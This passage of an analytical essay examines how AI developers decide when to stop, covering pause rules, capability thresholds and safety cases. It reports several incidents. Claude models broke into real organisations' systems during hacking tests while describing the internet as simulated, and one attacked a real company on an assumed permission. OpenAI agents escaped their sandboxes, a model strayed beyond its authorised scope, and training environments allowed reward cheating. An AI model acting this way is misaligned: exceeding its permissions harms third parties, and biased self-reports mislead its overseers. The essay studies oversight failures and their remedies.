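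It is less clear that the on-call staff should have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, because that depends on how often similar alerts turn out to be harmless. Suppose a team gets 100 such alerts a year and one of them is serious. If it stops work every time, 99 of those stops are needless. The policy is still worthwhile if ignoring the serious alert would do more than 99 times as much harm as one needless stop, which might well be the case when an agent is loose on a company's network.

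OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as NASA originally did.

### Anthropic's revised account

The right people can also receive a warning and misread it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the set-up and left the models connected. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, meaning that the main fault lay in the set-up rather than the model. It based this largely on Claude's written reasoning, in which the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

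In September Anthropic withdrew that reading. Its researchers had rerun the most worrying case, involving the Mythos 5 model, from several points in the transcript, changing the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards an answer that let it carry on with its task.

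The July explanation didn't fit all three cases. Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed an attack on it. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The company that built the agent had made the same mistake as a reviewer who accepts an agent's description of its own work.

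Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident. It had found the first three by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out some tests that had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was to investigate independently. The fourth incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That finding relies partly on the judgment of Claude, the model family under investigation.

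The first account was more convenient for a company that sells these models, so motivated reasoning may have played a part. Anthropic says it gave that account because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a reasonable aim, since waiting for a complete analysis would have delayed telling the affected organisations, but it could have disclosed the break-ins in July without saying why the models had carried them out. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers investigate strange behaviour by a model instead of treating it as a risk they already know, which is what Anthropic did by calling the incidents an "operational failure". The label was not entirely wrong, since Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

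### Duties without owners and monitoring that comes late

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), researchers at Oxford and the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, described several of these weaknesses in June, before the Hugging Face breach became public. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they analysed an imaginary AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software. They based the company on documents that real developers had published.

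They used three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis treats the published policies as a design and checks whether each duty has someone to carry it out and a way for that person to learn what is happening.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis takes each action that keeps the system safe, such as shutting down an agent, and looks for ways it could go wrong, including coming too late.
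- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks for trouble that arises when every part works acceptably but several are a little worse than usual at the same time.

With the first method, they found four duties with no named owner in the public documents: keeping the access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries (both required by California law), pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents also named someone who could widen the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it again. The companies may have assigned these duties internally. But after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules about which teams must respond and who can stop a run, which suggests that its earlier rules weren't clear enough.

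A correct decision to shut down an agent can come too late to help. The alert may sit in a queue, or the person who sees it may have to wait for approval. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives around 30 minutes later. A programmer may therefore accept an agent's code before the monitor has scored it. At Anthropic, according to the same article, people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

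The programmer may not be a strong check either. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, which can anchor her judgment as an AI's suggestion anchors a radiologist's. She then tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time.

With their third method, they identified a way that several safeguards can weaken together. For example, a company might grant a few exceptions to its access rules, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents write more code. Each choice makes sense at the time, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce safety.

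In a hypothetical company with three independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous changes, 0.1% of those changes (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If each check gradually weakens until it misses 30%, the share rises to 2.7%, or 27 times as many. If the checks also develop the same blind spots, so that they all miss the same changes, the share rises to 30%.

A new model can suddenly create a gap in monitoring, because the monitors are still set up for the old one. Over time, agents may write many of the tests and documents that people use to judge later code, so a consistent fault in the agents' work can end up in the tests that should catch it.

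Nobody has confirmed that these problems occur in practice. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions of how companies intend to operate, which can differ a lot from what staff do. They used language models to suggest possible failures and didn't rank the results by likelihood or severity. In analysing drift, they assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards, which might not hold for an AI agent. Developers could check for drift by tracking numbers such as the time between an alert and a response, the age of each exception to the access rules, and the amount of code per reviewer.

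### Groupthink

Many people would call the Challenger decision groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced this theory in 1972 to explain failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group under stress can value agreement so much that they keep their doubts to themselves, and each then takes the others' silence for consent. He thought this was more likely when the group had a forceful leader and little contact with outsiders.

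Part of the Challenger story fits the idea that people in close-knit groups keep their doubts to themselves. During the telephone conference, the Thiokol team broke off to talk privately. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then agreed to support the launch. But the engineers had already argued their case to NASA officials in other states, whom they could hardly have regarded as a close-knit group. Barkett and colleagues found that in all three disasters they examined, people raised concerns through the proper channels and others followed procedure in overruling them, so encouraging people to speak up wouldn't have been enough.

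The evidence for groupthink is also weaker than its fame suggests. Janis relied mainly on historical cases he chose himself, and later experiments have given mixed results. Close-knit groups do not reliably make worse decisions, although the claim that they do is central to the theory.

There is better evidence for a less famous finding, that groups spend most of their discussion on facts everyone knows and neglect facts only one member has. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies and found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best answer when the important facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them. This may be relevant to OpenAI's response on 5 July, although a fact can't come up in a discussion if the people who know it aren't there.

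### Disasters and organisations that avoid them

A more basic objection to all these histories is that people chose them because they ended badly. Investigators who search the records of a disaster will almost always find an ignored warning. To know whether ignoring warnings is dangerous, they would also have to count the ignored warnings that no disaster followed.

Imagine 1,000 risky projects, of which 10 end in disaster. In 8 of the 10, someone had overruled a safety warning. That sounds damning, but it is consistent with two very different situations:

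| | Projects that overruled a warning | Disasters among them | Other projects | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling is dangerous | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 2 (0.25%) |
| Overruling makes no difference | 800 | 8 (1%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |

Overruling a warning makes a disaster 16 times as likely in the first situation and has no effect in the second. An investigator who studied only the 10 disasters could not tell the two situations apart.

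Barkett and colleagues accept this. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and say these show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including healthcare, rail, and oil and gas. NASA was therefore probably not unusual, but researchers looking for normalized deviance will tend to study places where they expect to find it. The OpenAI incident has the same limitation, because it became public only after the agents had broken into another company. It would be more informative to know how many alerts OpenAI's staff dismissed in the first half of 2026, and how many of those turned out to matter.

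In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The group studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. According to later researchers, staff in such organisations treat small faults as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to day-to-day work, prepare to recover from errors, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

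On the carriers, even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior. The organisational theorist Karl Weick describes a seaman who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. His commander diverted the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the seaman received a formal commendation the next day. A member of the OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in May would have needed similar assurance that reporting this was worth the disruption.

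These studies show that a large organisation under pressure can keep paying attention to small warnings, so the drift that Vaughan described is not inevitable. But the researchers chose organisations that had succeeded, which is the same problem in reverse. Careless organisations that got lucky might have the same clean record, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell which of the five habits prevented accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, which had no record of an accidental detonation, and found a history of alarming near misses.

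Frontier developers also lack some of the conditions that helped the carriers. A carrier crew lands aircraft many times a day and finds out within seconds whether each landing went well, while an AI company may not learn for months that a test went wrong, as Anthropic's fourth incident shows. The equipment on a carrier also changes slowly enough for people to learn its faults. A navy loses little by stopping landings for an afternoon, but a developer that halts its most advanced model may fall behind a competitor, so a junior employee who raises the alarm there is asking the company to risk much more.

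## Rules fixed in advance for when to stop

A developer can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance what would make it stop. Suppose a company agrees in January to halt training if a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. At that point, no launch date depends on the answer. By October the model exists, a competitor has just released its own, and the people reading an ambiguous test result badly want to continue. The rule doesn't prevent motivated reasoning, but anyone who wants to continue has to argue against the company's earlier decision, and colleagues can see them doing it.

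### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used such rules for decades. In a clinical trial, they often compare a treatment with a placebo and check the results several times as the data come in. If they can stop whenever the treatment looks good, they will often mistake luck for a real effect. In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated that a useless treatment with a 5% chance of seeming to work in one check has a 14% chance of seeming to work in at least one of five. Researchers therefore decide beforehand how often they will check and how strong the evidence must be each time. Under a common scheme by O'Brien and Fleming, a trial with five checks stops at the first only if luck would produce such a strong result no more than about five times in a million.

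An AI developer can make the same mistake by repeating a test until it gets the result it wants. Suppose the rule is to stop if a model solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model can solve 55% of such tasks. On a set of 100, it will solve fewer than half about 13% of the time. If the team runs three fresh sets and relies on the lowest score, the chance of a score below half rises to about 35%.

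Who applies the rule also matters. In the 1980s many cardiologists prescribed drugs against irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, believing the drugs saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief. An independent board followed the results, while the doctors treating the patients did not know who was getting which pill. In 1989, on the board's advice, the trial stopped giving two of the drugs because patients taking them were dying more often. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on a placebo.

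Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found signs that committing to a measure in advance changes results. In their sample of 55 large trials funded by the heart institute of the US National Institutes of Health, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Some researchers also ignore what they registered. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their planned outcomes badly enough to need a correction.

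Clinical trials have advantages that AI developers lack. Deaths are easy to count, the placebo group shows what would have happened without the drug, and the people who recommend stopping don't work for the company that sells it.

### The parts of a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. To work as a stopping rule, it also needs a test, a response and someone to apply it. The table breaks down the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

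| Part | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ability | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| Test | No fixed test; Anthropic weighs the evidence |
| Safety margin | None, though Anthropic notes that earlier and easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible |
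| Response | More security, monitoring and reporting; a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Who declares it reached | In practice the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the risk assessment |
| Who may change the rule | The board, on a proposal from the same two people, after consulting a body of trustees |

The ability is the hardest part to define. Anthropic counts progress as doubled if one year brings as much as two ordinary years. If more computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold increase a year, doubled progress means an 81-fold increase. The company revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. It now doesn't count the threshold as crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

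The original 2023 policy included a safety margin. Anthropic tested its models whenever their "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level, so a model that had just passed one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to show how large it should be, but that uncertainty is an equally good argument for a larger buffer.

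Even a well-drafted capability threshold measures danger only indirectly. A model can exceed a threshold and pose little risk because its safeguards are good, or stay below every threshold and do damage because someone misconfigured a test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established risk management begins by setting criteria for acceptable risk. Their example of a safety goal is that no single failure shall cause loss of life.

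### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic built its policy on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a named level of ability, the company had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work couldn't keep up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

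The policy had some effect. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

But in the month Anthropic activated the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats at that level didn't require this protection, since a terrorist was more likely to trick the public model than to get a stolen copy from an employee. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it first had to meet it, so it can't easily show that convenience played no part.

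In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unconditional pledge to pause. The new version lists safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry, which Anthropic no longer promises to meet alone. The company gave three reasons:

- Its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.
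- The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, and it mostly didn't.
- Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company. RAND considers its highest security standard, against the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It admits this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

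Barkett and colleagues judged normalized deviance by whether a company changes its safety policy after learning something about safety or after a competitor acts. Anthropic's revision fits both descriptions. The company did learn that the tests were ambiguous, but that could have justified a lower threshold. Competition made a unilateral pause unattractive.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delays in two situations, both of which require that it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, where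 the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would have to make that judgement during the race.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it could have technically kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it considered this and decided that openly rewriting the policy was better.

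Companies also need some power to amend their rules, because early rules can be wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later the company concluded that the level of ability it had first considered didn't require those safeguards. If it hadn't been able to change the rule, it might have spent money and staff on the wrong danger. One compromise could be to let a company tighten a rule immediately but loosen it only for models it has not yet begun to train.

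There is some evidence that people keep commitments better when they can't simply cancel them. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Smokers offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't. Only 11% accepted the offer, which suggests that most people would rather not be bound.

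Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with published goals, and it grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to look for them. This was specific enough to check, but Anthropic chose the goal, thought it could probably meet it, and judged the result.

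### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards at two main levels. A model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is rated Critical if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development.

OpenAI has applied these levels before it was sure that a model had reached them. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path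 to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

"Cannot rule out" is a useful trigger because it puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue. If OpenAI had needed proof that Astra was dangerous, ambiguous tests would have been a reason to carry on. But developers can rule out less as models improve, so this trigger will go off often. A company is then likely to choose a response that it can sustain each time.

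OpenAI began giving Astra to selected customers two days after the Critical rating. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The release is consistent with the framework, which requires adequate safeguards rather than a halt, but OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

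OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announces the change and concludes that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in.

### What caused the pauses of 2026

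Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused or dropped work for safety reasons at least six times. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks.

| What stopped | Main cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests of unreleased models | Incident: models broke into real systems | Resumed by 31 August |
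| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Same incidents | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI's work on Astra under weaker controls (7 August) | Prior rule: Astra might be Critical | Restricted release from 3 September |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for upcoming products (announced 18 August) | Incident: the Hugging Face break-in | Resumed after two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
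| Training and most other use of OpenAI's most capable models (20 September) | Incident: a model reached the internet | Resumed on 1 October |
| Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Fresh judgement after poor safety tests | OpenAI shelved the release |

Only the pause of 7 August came mainly from a rule the company had published beforehand. Four pauses followed incidents. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI seems to have made a new judgement here rather than applied an existing rule, since its thresholds cover what a model can do and this problem was about what the model tended to do.

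Capability thresholds may have prevented harm that nobody will ever see, so this record doesn't show that they are useless. But the incidents happened during testing and training, where the main questions were whether the model could get out and whether it would try. Developers therefore need stopping rules for containment and behaviour too. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is one, and Fortune (2026) describes new monitoring tools that apply it automatically. The trigger is easy to observe, and stopping doesn't depend on anyone's courage.

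Deciding in advance what would end a pause is just as important. In September OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It had teams of AI agents attack its own systems, and the agents escaped from their sandboxes (sealed test environments) and reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed after 11 days. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier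 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic had used a stricter restart rule in the spring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was producing training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults, including ones that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. But it also found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Because the usefulness of the warnings depends on reviewers' judgement, Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

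These controls also require extra computing power. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). No incident had forced the delay, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company had just gone public and was facing protests and criticism from safety researchers, so reputation may have been part of the motive. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which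 suggests that investors don't always punish a delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### Competition and coordinated pacing

A developer might abandon a rule it believes in, as a simple example shows. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 3 points and a joint race at 1, because racing is dangerous. If one races while the other pauses, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company gains a point by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. If a company caught racing loses 5 points, racing is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

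That chance may be low. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in June against pausing alone. Anthropic said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. It wrote, "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos."

*Coordinated Pausing* describes how developers could stop together. They test their models for dangerous abilities, and whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers hear about it and pause related work too. They all study the ability and add precautions, and work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds. In the simplest version, only public pressure keeps developers to the scheme. In stronger versions, they sign an agreement, share an auditor or have a legal duty to stop. Agreements between competitors to hold back products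 can raise problems under competition law, which is one reason developers might want governments involved.

A common limit needs a common measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average these over the passage and reverse the sign:

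log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 scored 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a score of about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, then set further limits in the same way.

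Perplexity is a continuous number that developers can track during training, so it leaves less room for argument than a threshold like "could replace all our researchers". But Pachocki lists serious weaknesses. Developers use different test sets, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. Training a model to reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something more dangerous. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR's staff who wasn't sure perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently. No other developer had publicly agreed to the plan when Pachocki proposed it.

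Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, but that developers need to go slowly enough to stay safe, and he wants the law to slow all of them down. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes two of his proposals that would work as stopping rules. Under the first, authorities could block the training or release of a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Under the second, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, which would give people time to study it. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

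Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why the company would recognise that moment and act on it. Fixed rules are supposed to solve this problem, but a general promise to stop doesn't, because it doesn't name the evidence that would trigger a stop.

How long a pause can last also depends on who joins it. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If he is right, six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over its American competitors. If the leading American developers all stopped together, they could wait perhaps six months before a Chinese developer caught up. A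 longer pause would need China's agreement.

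## Safety cases, premortems and organised dissent

Anthropic's policy allows it to end certain delays once it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. OpenAI can release a dangerous model once it judges the safeguards adequate. Both companies need someone to argue for going ahead and someone else to judge that argument.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where accidents can kill people. Britain, for example, introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

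### How a safety case works

Someone writing a safety case starts with a claim about a particular use of an AI system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would invalidate a step in the argument.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. It claims that the release will add very little to the risk of an attack, because a filter blocks dangerous requests. The case might have three parts:

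| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks dangerous requests | Paid testers made 300 serious attempts to get past it, and all failed | None of the testers was a biologist |
| Staff catch people who keep trying | In drills, staff closed suspicious accounts within a day | An attacker could spread his questions over many accounts |
| Nobody can use the model without the filter | A security firm tried to steal the model and failed | An employee could copy it |

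The first two claims support each other, since an attacker has to beat the filter before the staff notice the attack. The third has no backup, because neither the filter nor the staff matter once an employee has copied the model. A reader can see this from the layout, which is much of the reason for writing the argument down.

Defeaters work in different ways. If a tester gets a recipe for a weapon out of the model, the first claim is false. If the testers' logs are incomplete, the evidence is unreliable. The defeater in the table weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, even if the evidence is reliable, because 300 failures by people who don't know biology are little guide to what a biologist could do.

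The author has to answer each defeater with more evidence or a change to the system, or admit that some doubt remains. For instance, if the filter let through one attempt in 1,000, all 300 test attempts would still fail about 74% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So the developer can't claim from these tests that the filter will stop a persistent attacker.

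### The Nimrod safety case

Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people working on this safety case had treated it as paperwork. The aircraft had flown for 30 years, so they assumed it was safe. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

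Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking engineers to prove a system safe invites confirmation bias, and that they should instead try to show that it is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents.

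Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one already includes the search Leveson wants, because it lists defeaters, which are reasons its argument might be wrong. But an author may list only the defeaters she can answer, so someone else should look for them too. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for being too compliant. A critic therefore also needs enough time and information, and must be able to refuse approval without losing the next contract.

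Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers rather than from the conclusion that the system was safe. The Nimrod, like Challenger, became a case study because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often safety cases fail.

### Why a tiny stated risk can mislead

Suppose an author does her best and concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if her argument is sound. The overall chance is

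P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk of serious harm at 1 in 10,000. A reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the possible flaw. If the developer refined its analysis until the stated risk was one in a million, the overall risk would only fall to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the chance of a flaw would do much more, bringing the risk down to about 1 in 1,700. So would a backup that limits the harm if the argument turns out to be wrong.

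Even a careful argument can have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, because small doubts about its parts add up. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the situation and its calculations. In an AI safety case, the theory might be that an AI system reveals its plans in its written reasoning, the model of the situation that the tests resemble real use, and the calculation a script that counts failures. If a reviewer is 95% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the tests given the theory, and 99% sure of the script, she should be only about 89% sure of the whole argument.

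Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong. Many of those errors were slips in rounding or copying that may not have changed any conclusion, so the rate of flaws that matter is probably below 11%.

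*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. A physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the paper argues for taking account of the chance that the safety assessment was wrong, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The risk of disaster would be lower than that, because a physicist can make a mistake about black holes without the Earth being in danger. Nobody knows how likely disaster is if the assessment is wrong.

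This is a weakness in the method, since a critic can make any project look dangerous by choosing a large enough number for that term. The formula is more useful for finding where the risk comes from than for calculating it exactly.

A flaw in an argument could also mean the true risk is lower than stated. This objection is reasonable if the stated risk is 50%, but there is hardly any room below one in a billion. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could reassure anyone. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument helps. If the developer in the example adds one that also has a 10% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%, and the overall risk falls to about 1 in 5,000. However, if both arguments rely on the same faulty tests, the second adds almost nothing.

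### Anthropic's risk reports

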